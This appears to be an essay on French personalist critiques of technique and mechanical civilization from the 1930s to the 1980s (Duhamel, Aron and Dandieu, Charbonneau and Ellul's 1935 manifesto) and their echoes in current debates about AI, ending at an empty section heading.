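# Christian Personalist Critiques of Technological Society in France and Their Implications for AI Risk

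## The thinkers, and what they meant by "person" and "technique"

Between about 1930 and 1988, a few French writers argued over what machines, and the methods of organization that came with them, were doing to people. The main figures were the novelist Georges Bernanos, the philosopher Emmanuel Mounier, the legal historian and sociologist Jacques Ellul, and Ellul's friend Bernard Charbonneau, who taught at a teachers' college. All four worked in or near personalism, a French movement that judged societies by what they did to persons and rejected both liberal individualism and collectivism. Mounier thought the fear of machines was largely misplaced, while the other three thought modern life was making people machine-like. None of the four expected machines to acquire aims of their own, so their work addresses only part of the present argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

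### The crisis and the two groups

The word "personalism" is older than the movement. The German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher used it in 1799, and Charles Renouvier introduced it into French in the title of a 1903 book. It has always covered more than one doctrine. In 1947 the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain counted at least a dozen personalist doctrines, some of which had nothing in common but the word "person", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personalism* entry.

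Loubet del Bayle (1998) argues in *Le mouvement personnaliste français des années 1930 et sa postérité* that French personalism began more as a rallying cry than as a philosophy. He contrasts 1928 with 1934. In 1928 the franc had recovered from the crisis of 1926, the Locarno agreements seemed to have pacified Europe, and prosperity looked general. By 1934 the Depression had reached Europe, Hitler governed Germany, and rioters in Paris had come close to bringing down the Third Republic. Some young intellectuals concluded that the slump, the weak parliaments and the spreading despair were symptoms of one "crisis of civilization". They did not think communism would cure it, because they said communists had inherited capitalism's devotion to matter and output. They rejected fascism for its worship of the state, though Loubet del Bayle concedes that the energy of both movements fascinated them.

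Ordre nouveau ("New Order") was the earlier of the two most important groups. It grew out of discussions between Alexandre Marc, a young Jew of Russian origin who soon converted to Catholicism, and his friends, and it took its name from a 1930 manifesto. Robert Aron and Arnaud Dandieu, both from the French socialist tradition, joined soon afterwards and wrote three books in quick succession. Historians disagree about who founded the group. Loubet del Bayle credits Marc, while Christian Roy, in *Introducing Personalist Papers*, credits Dandieu. Dandieu died in 1933, and the group's review ran from that year until 1938. Its members wanted to move power from the central state to regions, communes and trades. They also had plans for turning technical progress to human ends, including a guaranteed basic income. Membership did not require a dislike of science. The mathematician Claude Chevalley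 belonged to the group, as did Robert Gibrat, who later created the first tidal power station.

*Esprit* ("spirit", or "mind") was a review launched in October 1932. A librarian, an unemployed architect and a young lawyer had sketched the project, but it made little progress until Mounier joined them. He worked on it for the rest of his life. Most of the contributors were Christians, many of them Catholics, and they emphasized community more than Ordre nouveau did. The two circles did not much like each other. A third current, the Jeune Droite ("Young Right"), used the same vocabulary, but after the riots of 1934 it drifted towards the far right while *Esprit* moved left.

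*Esprit* outlived Ordre nouveau, so "personalism" came to mean Mounier's version of it. Roy has spent much of his career disputing this, and he has a case at least on chronology, since the Ordre nouveau manifesto appeared two years before the first issue of *Esprit*. The distinction between the groups matters for the critique of technology because Ellul and Charbonneau, who took that critique furthest, felt closer in many respects to Ordre nouveau than to *Esprit*.

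### Person, individual, mass

Mounier gives the plainest definition of a person. He writes in *Principles of a Personalist Civilisation* that to live as a person is to exercise "a maximum of initiative, responsibility, and spiritual life". He adds that nobody may treat a person merely as part of a whole, whether a family, a class, a nation or humanity itself, and this condition has large political consequences.

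This could be mistaken for liberalism, so Mounier took care to distinguish the person from the individual. The individual, as he used the word, is centred on himself. He has interests and rights, and he sees other people mainly as helps or obstacles. Someone becomes a person by turning outward. Mounier called this "decentralization", a word the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, by which he meant that the self must stop putting itself at the centre before it can have a personal life.

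In 1935 Ellul went to a Nazi rally in Germany out of curiosity, and the modern propaganda he saw there frightened him badly. From then on, as Rollison (2017) explains in *Ellul and Personalism*, he used "person" to mean the opposite of a member of a mass. Members of a mass all react alike, without thinking, whereas people in a community remain distinct from the group and take part in it deliberately.

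A small-town baker, for example, is an individual when he sets his prices, pays his taxes and insists on his right to sell to whom he likes. He is part of a mass when he shouts in a stadium because everyone else is shouting. He is a person when he knows that one of his customers has lost her job, lets her pay next week, and takes responsibility for the loss if she never does. The same man can live in all three ways, and personalists wanted to know which of them a given society made easy and which it made nearly impossible.

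The definition is imprecise. Nobody has a measure of initiative or responsibility, still less of spiritual life, and two observers could disagree about what the same factory did to the persons inside. Mounier also held that the idea had to rest on something deeper than legal rights. He thought a defence of civil liberties without that basis would be weak and might end up protecting only private privileges. Christians, he wrote, find that basis in the belief that God made man in his own image, but he did not make the belief a condition of affirming the person's absolute value. Readers without his faith, including one of the four main figures, could therefore keep the concept.

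### Technique and the machine

Ellul's central term, "technique", is easier to misunderstand in English than in French. His 1954 book, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("Technique, or the stake of the century"), appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*, and many readers have taken it for a book about machines. Ellul rejects that reading at the start. He defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity.

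Three parts of that definition matter. People arrive at the method by reasoning about results, where earlier generations might have followed custom or taste. Only the most efficient of several workable methods qualifies. And the definition covers every field, so propaganda, medicine, schooling and sport have their techniques just as steelmaking does.

Ellul called the machine pure technique, the model that all other technique tends toward, and he granted that historically everything began with it. But he thought it had become a small part of the whole. He argued this against the historian Arnold Toynbee, who took some comfort in believing that the age of technique was giving way to an age of organization. Ellul replied that organization is technique, applied to offices and populations. Its characteristic method is standardization. Someone works out in advance every difficulty that might arise,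 along with its solution, so that the organization can rely on instructions and needs much less from the particular people who carry them out.

A personnel file shows how this works without a machine. A ministry keeps a cardboard folder on each clerk, filled in by hand under the same headings: date of entry, examinations passed, days absent, and a mark out of twenty from each superior. An official who has never met the clerk can use the folder to decide on a promotion or a transfer, and the rules are meant to ensure that any other official would decide the same way. The clerk soon learns the headings and begins to work to satisfy them. The ministry has gained speed and probably some fairness, since family connections now count for less, but the superior no longer needs to know the clerk. If the baker's customer had applied to a lender with a similar form, she might well have got her credit,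 but nobody would have had to know her or answer for her.

For Ellul, the difference between machines and technique mattered in practice. People can take a position towards a machine because it is outside them, but this becomes much harder once technique extends to how they are taught, hired, treated and persuaded. He also argued that technique had become autonomous, developing by its own logic while morals and politics adjust to it. That claim is far stronger than his definition requires. A reader can accept that the personnel file and the loom are both examples of technique without believing that nobody controls it. The definition is also broad enough to cover the assembly line, the catechism class and the vaccination campaign, so apparent evidence for Ellul's concept can be found almost anywhere.

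### Four writers under one label

Bernanos (1888–1948) was the furthest from the movement. He was a Catholic and a monarchist, famous for his novels before he turned to polemic, and he belonged to neither *Esprit* nor Ordre nouveau. The closest he came was a "Message to young Frenchmen" in the first issue of *Réaction*, a review that dissidents from the royalist league Action française had founded. The younger men did read him. In November 1938 Ellul reviewed *Les Grands Cimetières sous la lune*, Bernanos's attack on the killings by Franco's side in the Spanish Civil War, for the periodical *Le Semeur*. The *Bibliographie de Jacques Ellul (1912-1994) depuis 1935 jusqu'en 2022* (2025), from the International Jacques Ellul Society (IJES), lists the piece. Bernanos is included here because of one late book, *La France contre les robots*, and because of what he thought people were turning into.

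The public saw Mounier (1905–1950), a Catholic philosopher from Grenoble, as the movement's leader, and he took the most care in defining its terms. Unlike the others, he defended technology. After the war he wrote a reply to the critics of machines, many of them fellow Christians, and their arguments are easier to judge when compared with his.

Ellul (1912–1994) spent his career as a professor at Bordeaux. He came from a free-thinking family, converted to Christianity, and for a time hoped the Reformed Church would bring social change. He wrote theology and sociology in parallel, and most of his readers know only one or the other. His fame began in America, where Aldous Huxley promoted *The Technological Society* because he thought it proved what he had tried to say in *Brave New World*.

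Charbonneau (1910–1996) could have pursued a university career with his qualifications in history and geography, but he chose a small teachers' college so that he could live in the country near the Pyrenees. He did not share his friend Ellul's Christian faith. Roy's *Ecological Personalism* calls him a "reverent agnostic" with no religious affiliation, and according to Ingrand (2022), in *Bernard Charbonneau et Jacques Ellul*, he described himself as a post-Christian spiritualist. He said openly that his ends, including the primacy of the person and the love of one's neighbour, came from Christian history.

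Ellul and Charbonneau, both from Bordeaux, probably met at school around 1927. Ingrand, a Protestant pastor, thinks little separated them apart from Christian belief. Roy sees more disagreement, since Charbonneau complained for years that Ellul wrote too much about technique and too little about science. But Roy also shows how much they shared the work. Charbonneau had the original intuition about technique and asked Ellul to develop it, while he himself worked on the state. In the Charbonneaus' copy of his 1954 book, Ellul wrote that it was "their work as much as mine".

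They had joined Mounier soon after *Esprit* appeared, and ran a regional group that discussed the state of society on camping trips in the mountains. By 1937 they had left. Ellul later gave several reasons, which Rollison sets out: too much publishing and too little action, a Parisian habit of treating provincials as junior partners, and a drift to the left. His last reason was theological. Mounier's Catholicism made him hopeful about what human beings could do, whereas Ellul thought the person fragile and unable to get free of itself without God. This largely explains why the two men later disagreed about the same machines. Mounier's confidence in people would lead him to expect them to master new tools, while Ellul's belief that they are easily captured would lead him to look first at what the tools do to their users.

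"Christian personalist" is therefore a loose label. It fits Mounier exactly and Ellul with some reservations. Bernanos was a Christian but not part of the personalist movement, while Charbonneau was a personalist who did not belong to the Church. "Personalist" took on a broader meaning after 1945, when, Roy notes, many of the technocrats who modernized France took their ideology from Mounier's circle. Charbonneau regarded that as a betrayal.

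### Two terms from the AI debate

A takeover scenario is a forecast in which AI systems pursue their own aims and people lose control of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend an extreme version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

Present-harm framing is the view that AI policy should deal first with harms already occurring, such as surveillance, dependence, lost work and damage to people's thinking. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take this position in *The AI Con* (2025). They see talk of machines seizing power as a distraction from what companies are doing with AI now.

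The two are compatible, since one is a prediction and the other an order of priorities. A person could believe the prediction and still put present harms first, perhaps because those harms seem easier to act on.

### Main works, 1930 to 1988

- **1930:** Ordre nouveau, *Manifeste pour un ordre nouveau*
- **1931:** Robert Aron and Arnaud Dandieu, *Le Cancer américain* ("The American Cancer")
- **1932:** first issue of *Esprit*, with Mounier's essay "Refaire la Renaissance"
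- **1935:** Charbonneau and Ellul, "Directives pour un manifeste personnaliste"
- **1936:** Mounier, *Manifeste au service du personnalisme*
- **1937:** Charbonneau, "Le sentiment de la nature, force révolutionnaire", in a newsletter with a circulation of eighty
- **1947:** Bernanos, *La France contre les robots* ("France against the Robots")
- **1948:** Mounier, *La Petite Peur du XXe siècle* ("The Little Fear of the Twentieth Century")
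- **1954:** Ellul, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*; in English in 1964
- **1969:** Charbonneau, *Le Jardin de Babylone* ("The Garden of Babylon")
- **1973:** Charbonneau, *Le Système et le chaos*
- **1977:** Ellul, *Le Système technicien* ("The Technical System")
- **1980:** Charbonneau, *Le Feu vert* ("The Green Light")
- **1987:** Charbonneau, *L'État*, which he had written in the 1940s and first put out himself around 1952
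- **1988:** Ellul, *Le Bluff technologique*

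## Mechanical civilization: French critiques of America between the wars

When French writers of the 1920s and 1930s attacked "America", they often meant not just the United States but any mechanical civilization, one that judges work, food, music and eventually people as a manager judges a production line, by quantity, speed and uniformity. They drew their examples from the United States because Frederick Taylor had timed workmen's movements there and Henry Ford had set up his assembly lines. Two books show how far apart the critics could be. Georges Duhamel hated what he saw on a visit to the United States, while Robert Aron and Arnaud Dandieu, soon to be leading members of Ordre nouveau, thought that Europe had the same kind of civilization.

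### Duhamel in Chicago

Duhamel was a doctor turned novelist. His *Scènes de la vie future* ("Scenes of Future Life", 1930) was France's most-read text about America for two or three generations, according to Five Books' *America*.

Duhamel is more careful in his preface than the book's reputation suggests. He recalls that before 1914 he worked among doctors and scientists who thought of civilization as the property of nearly the whole world. A surgeon might draw on the discoveries of twenty peoples in a single operation. Moral and scientific progress seemed to be the same thing until the war separated them. According to Droixhe (2022), in *Gustave Charlier, Georges Duhamel, André Maurois, Jules Romains et l'Amérique (1920-1940)*, Duhamel was left with two ideas of civilization, a moral one that made peoples more humane and a mechanical one that he called "Baconian", after Francis Bacon,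 because it rested entirely on applying the inductive method.

He did not think Europe could keep moral civilization and leave the machines to others. He wrote that very little remains of civilization if it includes only works and ideas that nobody could ever turn against human beings. His title reflects his view that the Americans were an older people than the French in material civilization, and were already acting out scenes from France's future. He expected Europe to show the same marks in less than twenty years.

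The Chicago slaughterhouses are the most famous of these scenes. In a passage quoted by Damamme (2022) in *Le « cancer américain »*, Duhamel calls them the "kingdom of scientific death" and describes animals pumped, sucked and drained away by the long butchery trains. He uses the verbs of plumbing, as if the pigs were a flow of material. The efficiency that impressed so many visitors disgusts him. In 1936, the novelist Henry de Montherlant applied the image to people when he wrote of being directed like a herd of pigs that machines sort in an American factory.

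The cinema scene is better, because Duhamel observes the effects on himself. He notices that the moving pictures have replaced his own thoughts and that he is hearing music without listening to it. When he forces himself to listen, he decides it is canned music. He imagines a black brick building somewhere in the middle of the country where workers kill music as they kill pigs, then salt it, cook it and sell it in tins called records. He makes the men who cut its throat Black, a racist detail that adds nothing to the argument. He recognizes ten bars of Wagner's wedding march, some Haydn, some Beethoven, four bars of *Tristan*, probably for a kiss, and Schubert's *Unfinished Symphony*, while the audience chews gum and dozes.

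Duhamel complains that the cinema has cut whole works into parts that fit any film, and that audiences are losing the ability to attend to anything. He then goes much further, saying that half a century of American cinema would lead a people to the worst decadence and that he would give up every film in the world for one play by Molière.

Gabriel Audisio published the scene in La Revue musicale's *La Musique mécanique jugée par deux écrivains* (1930), alongside an opposing view from the writer Jean-Richard Bloch. Bloch pointed out that ninety-nine out of a hundred French people used to die without ever hearing an orchestra. Only Parisians could hope to hear Debussy's *Ibéria*, and only every two or three years. Radio and the gramophone had raised a composer's possible audience from hundreds to millions in about five years, a change Bloch compared to the invention of printing.

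Bloch's ninety-nine is surely a guess, but Duhamel has no answer to the point behind it. Duhamel could recognize the Beethoven because he belonged to the small public that already knew it. Bloch, however, says little about how the new audience of millions would listen. Records might well let a farmer in the Creuse hear his first symphony and also get him used to leaving it on while he eats.

### Aron and Dandieu: America as a method

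Aron and Dandieu's *Le Cancer américain* (1931) starts from the idea that America had stopped being a territory and had become a framework for thought and action. In a sentence that Damamme quotes, they call America "a method, a technique, a sickness of the mind". "Technique" already means more than machinery here, some twenty years before Ellul gave the word his own definition.

A reviewer who signed as D. M. in the Chilean journal *Atenea* set out the argument in *El cáncer americano*. According to this argument, a man with cancer tends to blame a recent blow or a bad meal, and Europeans were making the same mistake when they blamed their troubles on the war. Their troubles had begun earlier, when industry and banking came to dominate the whole of life and rational mechanism overruled the concrete attachments and feelings that Aron and Dandieu considered the real sources of progress. The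 United States had taken this furthest because it was a state made from a theory, without roots in soil and custom. But its European founders had brought the rigid spirit of organization with them.

Aron and Dandieu chose cancer as their image and rejected infection, which comes from outside and can be fought with outside remedies. In a cancer, one part of the body stops growing in balance with the rest and grows for its own sake until it kills the body and dies with it. They thought something like this had happened to one human faculty, apparently abstract calculation.

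They used the same idea to explain the slump. People panic when they lose touch with the things that ordinarily reassure them, and credit helps to cut them off. The review gives no example, but a bank depositor could serve as one. If she knows her banker and the mill to which he has lent her savings, she can judge a rumour about the mill. If her money has passed through three institutions into the bonds of a foreign railway, she has no way to judge a rumour about the railway, and her safest course is to withdraw her money when everyone else does. On this account, the panic of 1929 came from the method itself, and a country could import such a panic along with the method.

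D. M. added a Soviet example. Anatoly Lunacharsky, the Bolshevik writer and politician, had observed that old Russia was becoming Americanized, and the Five-Year Plan depended on American technique. If so, the method could spread fairly easily across the deepest political divide of the time.

Duhamel disliked skyscrapers, jazz, chewing gum and films, and a reader could conclude that France would be safe if it kept its taste. Aron and Dandieu, by contrast, thought taste offered no protection. To them, a Paris banker who knew Racine by heart and had never seen a Western could be as American as Ford. Damamme calls their book a turning point because earlier critics worried that machines distracted people, while Aron and Dandieu worried that people were turning into machines. That seems a little generous, since Duhamel had already felt the pictures replace his thoughts in a cinema. Aron and Dandieu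 did add a cause, which they located in Europe.

Aron and Dandieu's argument has a weakness that Duhamel's does not. If America exists wherever people use the method, no fact about the United States can count against the diagnosis. The argument also relies heavily on the comparison with cancer. Every society calculates, so Aron and Dandieu needed some way other than intuition to tell when calculation has become excessive.

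The theme still spread quickly. Daniel-Rops, a Catholic writer who popularized Ordre nouveau's ideas, published *Le Monde sans âme* ("The World without a Soul") in 1932. Loubet del Bayle finds that all the young groups of the period treated "Americanism" as a main symptom of a crisis of civilization. One of these young writers complained that man now seemed to be a machine for consuming and producing, with no other purpose. Jean de Fabrègues, of the Jeune Droite, wrote that people were working for taller buildings and faster cars and had become the slaves of things.

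### Old complaints and new ones

Much of the interwar French criticism of America was not new. In *L'Ennemi américain* (2002), the historian Philippe Roger traces French anti-Americanism to eighteenth-century naturalists. *La sœur ennemie* (Guellec, 2003), a review of the book, gives some of his examples. Cornelius de Pauw wrote in 1768 that dogs in America did not bark, and Paul Claudel, then French ambassador in Washington, was still repeating the claim in 1933. The complaint that America had no culture was just as old. Roger concludes that French writers were using the United States as a scapegoat for their own fears and guilt rather than really criticizing it. They had new motives after 1918, when the United States expected France to repay its war debts.

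The critics disagreed about whether America was too varied or too uniform. André Siegfried, a political scientist whose study of the United States appeared in 1927, worried that immigration was making the country too mixed, and he contrasted it with the "basic homogeneity" of the French. Gustave Charlier, a Belgian literary historian who first visited that same year, thought a steamroller had passed over these differences and left the same shaven necks and pale suits.

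Some of Duhamel's details are also inaccurate. He wrote that the men who had built the Chicago skyscraper would tear it down within thirty years, but the Wrigley Building and the Tribune Tower, both from the 1920s, are still there. Cinema musicians in Paris also patched their accompaniments together from famous pieces, so the musical paste was not uniquely American. In 1946 the novelist Roger Vailland complained that Duhamel had painted in black and white and had never noticed that there was something to understand in America, citing Orson Welles, Faulkner and Steinbeck among his examples.

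Montherlant admitted in a letter to Paul Morand that he had no solid reason for disliking the United States, and Damamme finds that he mostly repeated the clichés of the day. One of his complaints against the Americans was that sprinters no longer dug their own starting holes for the hundred metres.

But a long-standing prejudice can sometimes be right. Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, told the visiting writer André Maurois in 1939 that science enables us to make nature do what we want but does not show us what we ought to want. He blamed universities that chased enrolments and rich donors. His view is close to Duhamel's split between mechanical and moral civilization, but Hutchins was American, so French resentment cannot explain why he held it.

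Roger's finding damages Duhamel's book more than Aron and Dandieu's. Duhamel's evidence consists of impressions, and his contempt for American culture repeats a very old pattern. Aron and Dandieu had partly conceded the point in advance by saying that the disease was Europe's own. Roger's history still makes their title hard to defend, because they had traced the method to European settlers and found it at work in European banks, so the word "American" added little except the hostility of an existing quarrel.

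### Silicon Valley as the new America

Charlier had gone to America to teach at Stanford, and he loved it. Within eight days a delegation of students asked him for more work, which had never happened to him in Brussels. The campus stood among farmland in the Santa Clara valley, now better known as Silicon Valley. Some French critics write about Silicon Valley much as Duhamel wrote about Chicago.

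In *World Siliconization*, an English extract from his book *La silicolonisation du monde*, the philosopher Éric Sadin argues that a "spirit of Silicon Valley" has spread by what he calls self-colonization. Colonizers used to take territory by force, but governments now import the Silicon Valley model themselves because they believe it has universal value and measure their own economies against it. His main example is La French Tech, the state-backed label for start-ups. He also quotes an official of France's public investment bank who said it was necessary to adapt to whatever Silicon Valley does. A book review in La Vie des idées (2020) describes the same enthusiasm without his alarm, noting that French leaders of supposedly different parties all saw in California the promise of an industrial revival.

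On 10 February 2025, while President Macron's government hosted heads of state and technology executives at an AI summit in the Grand Palais, Sadin and the national journalists' union held a counter-summit, "For a humanism of our time", at the nearby Théâtre de la Concorde. A group of artists' unions backed it in *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025). In a Green Left article, Sadin said he wanted to hear from people whose work AI had already changed. Teachers would describe pupils who gave their homework to ChatGPT, and literary translators would describe publishers who paid them less to repair a machine's draft. He also wanted each trade to draw up a charter of minimum demands. Eight months later he told Libération (2025) that the event had drawn a crowd but the momentum had then collapsed.

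Sadin's work closely resembles the interwar books in places. Like Aron and Dandieu, he uses an American place name for a method that Europeans have adopted willingly. They too wrote of a kind of colonization, carried out partly through the suggestive power of advertising. Sadin's description of generative AI as a machine for grinding up culture is similar to Duhamel's image of a slaughterhouse for music.

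Sadin would resist that last comparison. He says that artists who liken AI to the arrival of photography or cinema are badly wrong, because those were new disciplines, whereas AI takes over the human capacity to produce words, images and sounds. His argument has some merit, since even a bad film needed people to write and act it. But Duhamel was just as sure in 1930 that the cinema was a special case, and his mistake is a reason to ask Sadin for evidence of effects on particular people, which the counter-summit set out to collect. Sadin is also less inclined than Duhamel to blame foreigners. In the Libération interview he calls it childish to point at the big bad wolves of the technology industry, and holds companies, politicians, employers and the billions of people who enjoy the convenience responsible.

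The resemblance does not show that he got the idea from the 1930s. His account of self-colonization draws on Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology, on Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist who wrote about colonial rule, and on the anthropologist Dan Sperber's work on how ideas spread. He mentions neither Duhamel nor Aron and Dandieu there or in his article on the counter-summit, though evidence of a debt may turn up elsewhere in his books. Roger's history offers a simple explanation for the resemblance. French writers have used these phrases about America for a very long time, so a critic can pick them up without having read Duhamel.

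## Anonymous powers and chosen austerity: the 1935 directives of Charbonneau and Ellul

Aron and Dandieu had described a method that could take hold in any country. Charbonneau and Ellul, both in their twenties and strongly influenced by Ordre nouveau, concluded that nobody was in charge of that method. They set out the argument in a 1935 manifesto of 83 numbered points.

Very few people read the text at the time. According to Roy, it came out as "Origine de notre révolte" ("Origin of Our Revolt") in the newsletter of the Bordeaux personalist group. The political scientist Patrick Chastenet published it in a journal only in 1999, under the title historians now use, "Directives pour un manifeste personnaliste" ("Guidelines for a Personalist Manifesto"). In 2014 the publisher Seuil opened a collection of the two friends' early texts with it, *Nous sommes des révolutionnaires malgré nous* ("We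 Are Revolutionaries in Spite of Ourselves").

### A world that nobody runs

Charbonneau and Ellul describe growing up into a world that had organized itself without them. Everyone filled a place in it, but nobody controlled the whole.

Charbonneau and Ellul based much of their explanation on size. One person can understand a workshop or a village, and can usually tell when it has grown too big. They thought modern institutions had passed that point. Rollison quotes their warning that people who give up being the measure of their world lose all measure. After that, no one thinks of stopping a bank or a city from growing, however large it gets.

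Institutions reach this size through concentration. Capital gathers in fewer firms, decisions in the ministries and people in the big cities. Each concentration encourages the others, since a large firm needs large lenders and a state big enough to deal with it. The individual loses any means of fighting back. A tenant could plead with or shame a landlord who lived in the same village, but when an insurance company owns the building, the tenant meets a clerk who applies a rule. The manager who wrote the rule was trying to match what other companies earn, and the shareholders have never heard of the building. The tenant has nobody to argue with, even though all of these people may be doing their jobs well.

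Charbonneau and Ellul thought technique made this concentration possible. Stéphane Lavignotte, in RdL (2012), finds the main ideas of Ellul's mature theory already in the manifesto: technique explains more about society than the economy does, starts to develop on its own, and grows until it crushes people. If so, a change of ownership will not help much. If the state took over the insurance company, the tenant would still face the same clerk and the same rule.

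For this reason the two friends refused to choose among the political camps of the 1930s. Around 1936 Charbonneau dismissed the quarrels between fascists, liberals and communists as "spectacular reformisms", because all three believed in a progress measured in quantities. Ellul took the argument further in "Le fascisme, fils du libéralisme" ("Fascism, Son of Liberalism"), which *Esprit* published in February 1937. He argued that fascism came from technique as well as from liberalism. In his account, liberal society had tried to absorb technique, then to stop it and finally to master it. Mastering it required violence and a clear view of the situation. Liberals lacked that view, so fascists took over the task.

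Roy (2023), in *Mass Movements, the Sacred, and Personhood in Ellul and Bataille*, objects that liberal governments had another way to respond. Under the New Deal, Roosevelt's administration brought in expert managers and gave them wider powers without a dictatorship. In France, similar experts went on modernizing the country under the left-wing Popular Front, the Vichy regime and the governments after 1945. This history supports the claim that technique can flourish under any regime, but it counts against Ellul's stronger claim that technique had left liberal society only one possible response.

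The manifesto's position also makes it too easy to treat the differences between regimes as minor, though Charbonneau and Ellul did not live as if they were. For a while, Charbonneau considered fighting in the Spanish Civil War. The Vichy authorities dismissed Ellul from his university post for a remark about Marshal Pétain, and he hid Jews and escaped prisoners on a farm in the Gironde.

### Who answers when nobody decided?

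Anonymous power, in the sense the manifesto's argument requires, is power over people's lives that no identifiable person exercises. Many people do what their positions require, and the combined result constrains everyone, but none of them chose it or could have prevented it by acting differently alone. Secret power is different because the people who hold it could be identified. In 1935 many French politicians were blaming the "two hundred families" who supposedly ran the Bank of France, but Charbonneau and Ellul expected little from exposing such people.

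Sébastien Morillon, in *Actes colloque Bernard Charbonneau Habiter la terre*, reports that Charbonneau first became aware of the great change in modern life when cars took over his street in Bordeaux. Cars also let the suburbs spread, so the countryside he had reached by tram as a boy was now much further away. Nobody had chosen these changes. Each driver had only decided to buy a car, and the street would have been just as full if one of them had kept his bicycle. The manufacturers wanted sales and had no plans for his street.

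The city council is harder to excuse. It could presumably have limited parking or planned the suburbs around the tramway. If the councillors saw what was happening and had the authority to act, it is reasonable to hold them responsible for doing nothing, even though they did not cause the traffic. So even when nobody decided on an outcome, someone may still be responsible for it, and people may need to look for whoever could have stepped in.

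Ellul later learned how weak that authority can be. He sat on the Bordeaux council for six months after the Liberation, and Lavignotte writes that the city's departments presented their proposals as the only possible ones, on technical grounds that the elected members could not dispute. The councillors had to answer to the voters for choices that only the unelected officials had the knowledge to make.

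This is probably the best evidence for the manifesto's argument, although it came ten years later. But an official had still chosen which options to work out in detail, and the councillors could have voted no or hired their own engineer to look for alternatives. Power of this kind seems to be a matter of degree, and a council can reduce it by making its experts show what they rejected and why, though Charbonneau and Ellul had little interest in such reforms.

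Charbonneau and Ellul wrote that in the capitalist state, financial powers oppress people less than "a bourgeois ideal of security, of comfort, of guarantee" does. On this view, the tenant who wants a safe pension helps to create the insurance company that raises his rent, and the driver stuck in traffic helps to cause it. The anonymous powers depend on what ordinary people want, so a revolution has to begin with those wants.

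### The ascetic city

The manifesto ends with a call for "an ascetic city so that man may live", which Ingrand quotes. Charbonneau and Ellul had in mind a milder asceticism than that of monks. They wanted a revolution against both poverty and wealth that would give everyone a material and spiritual minimum. They thought people were dying from an inflamed desire for material pleasures, and some from having no such pleasures at all. Members of the city would voluntarily limit their own consumption, so no ministry would have to impose rationing.

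Roy thinks this may be among the first Western appeals to restrain economic growth for the sake of quality of life. Charbonneau and Ellul favored restraint because they thought that people who need less are harder to govern through their needs, not because coal or soil would run out.

The city was to be a federation of small groups that lived and campaigned together. Members were supposed to start living differently at once, without waiting to capture the state. Ellul had already titled an article of about 1934 "Personalism, Immediate Revolution".

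One objection is that thirty people who give up cars and radios have no effect on the stock exchange. This is a stronger objection to Charbonneau and Ellul than to most advocates of simple living, because the two men had argued that individuals are powerless against these institutions, and a small group is not much stronger. If the groups multiplied until they mattered, they would need offices, funds and membership lists, and would begin to look like the organizations they opposed. The guaranteed minimum, which Charbonneau and Ellul took from Ordre nouveau's plan for a basic income, raises the same difficulty, since it is hard to see how anyone could pay an income to every French citizen without a large administration and detailed records.

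A federation was meant to avoid this by linking many groups without a strong centre, but it never had enough groups to test whether that would work. The remaining, more modest defence is that such groups might preserve the habits of judgment and self-reliance that people would need before they could resist anything larger. That has some value, but it leaves the power of the banks and ministries unchanged.

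### Barns, newspapers and trout

Charbonneau and Ellul visited Mounier in Paris in 1933 and then founded a Bordeaux group of "friends of *Esprit*". Its members got to know one another in 1934 by walking from barn to barn and staying in mountain chalets. At Christmas 1935 Charbonneau took his group from Bayonne, where he was teaching, on a three-day camp in the Basque mountains. By 1937 a shared newsletter served personalists in Bordeaux, Bayonne, Pau and Toulouse. Charbonneau intended the later camps at Peyranère (1938) and Nistos (1939) as first versions of real revolutionary communities.

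In town, members met in press clubs to take apart newspaper clichés, a method they borrowed from the Catholic novelist Léon Bloy. *Charbonneau's Science vs Ellul's Technique* (Roy, 2024) records that Charbonneau also gave a public lecture in Bordeaux on 15 January 1936, "Le Progrès contre l'Homme" ("Progress against Man"). At *Esprit*'s first congress that year, the other delegates called the south-westerners the "Gascon group", after their region, and historians now speak of Gascon personalism.

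Charbonneau wrote its main text, "Le sentiment de la nature, force révolutionnaire" ("Feeling for Nature as a Revolutionary Force"), between March and May 1937, just after a miserable spell of military service. One night on guard duty he had talked with a comrade named Fraboul, a photoengraver from Nantes and a strictly orthodox left-wing militant, who longed for a simple life close to nature. Charbonneau had often heard that only well-fed bourgeois felt this way. In the essay he wrote that the love of nature belongs to human beings and not to a class. Fraboul's case does not prove that, but it is a fair counterexample to the claim that no worker could feel it.

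Charbonneau argued that human beings have no strength without civilization and disappear when there is too much of it, so he did not want a return to nature. They risk becoming beasts in nature or cogs in the social machine, and in 1937 he thought the second danger was the pressing one. He valued nature because it resists people and so demands their own effort and attention. An angler working up a stream for trout has to know every stump, notice the wind and learn when the insects rise, and no organization can do this for him. A tourist looks at a famous view and goes back to the same life. Laberge (2015), reviewing *Nous sommes des révolutionnaires malgré nous*, notes that Charbonneau treated tourism as a bourgeois offshoot of the real feeling for nature.

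His boldest claim was that the feeling for nature "must be to Personalism what class consciousness has been to socialism". Socialists had persuaded workers that their private miseries had a common cause. Charbonneau hoped to do the same for people who felt stifled in cities, and he proposed local societies such as the Friends of the Landes, after the forest south of Bordeaux, or the Friends of the Basque Mountain. The comparison fails in an important respect, because class consciousness gave workers an opponent, the employer, and a weapon, the strike. By the manifesto's account, the Gascons' opponent could not be named or located, and it is not obvious what members of these societies could have refused to do that would have had a noticeable effect.

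### The break with Mounier

Charbonneau and Ellul wanted *Esprit* to commit to definite revolutionary action. They failed to persuade the second congress, in 1937, and Roy says they left because the movement seemed likely to remain a liberal debating club. The separation was probably gradual. Historians date it to 1937 or 1938, Ellul was unsure of the date, and *Esprit* still printed an article by Charbonneau on school reform in November 1937.

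Centralism was one cause, since the Gascons believed in federation and resented direction from Paris. The evidence that they also split over technical progress is less direct, because Ellul did not mention machines among the reasons he gave in 1950. But the 1936 lecture had attacked progress by name, and Mounier's 1948 defence of machines made the disagreement explicit. After the break the two friends moved closer to Ordre nouveau, but its review soon closed. By then Ellul had left to teach in Montpellier and Strasbourg, and the war ended what remained of the movement shortly afterwards.

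### Did political ecology begin in Bordeaux?

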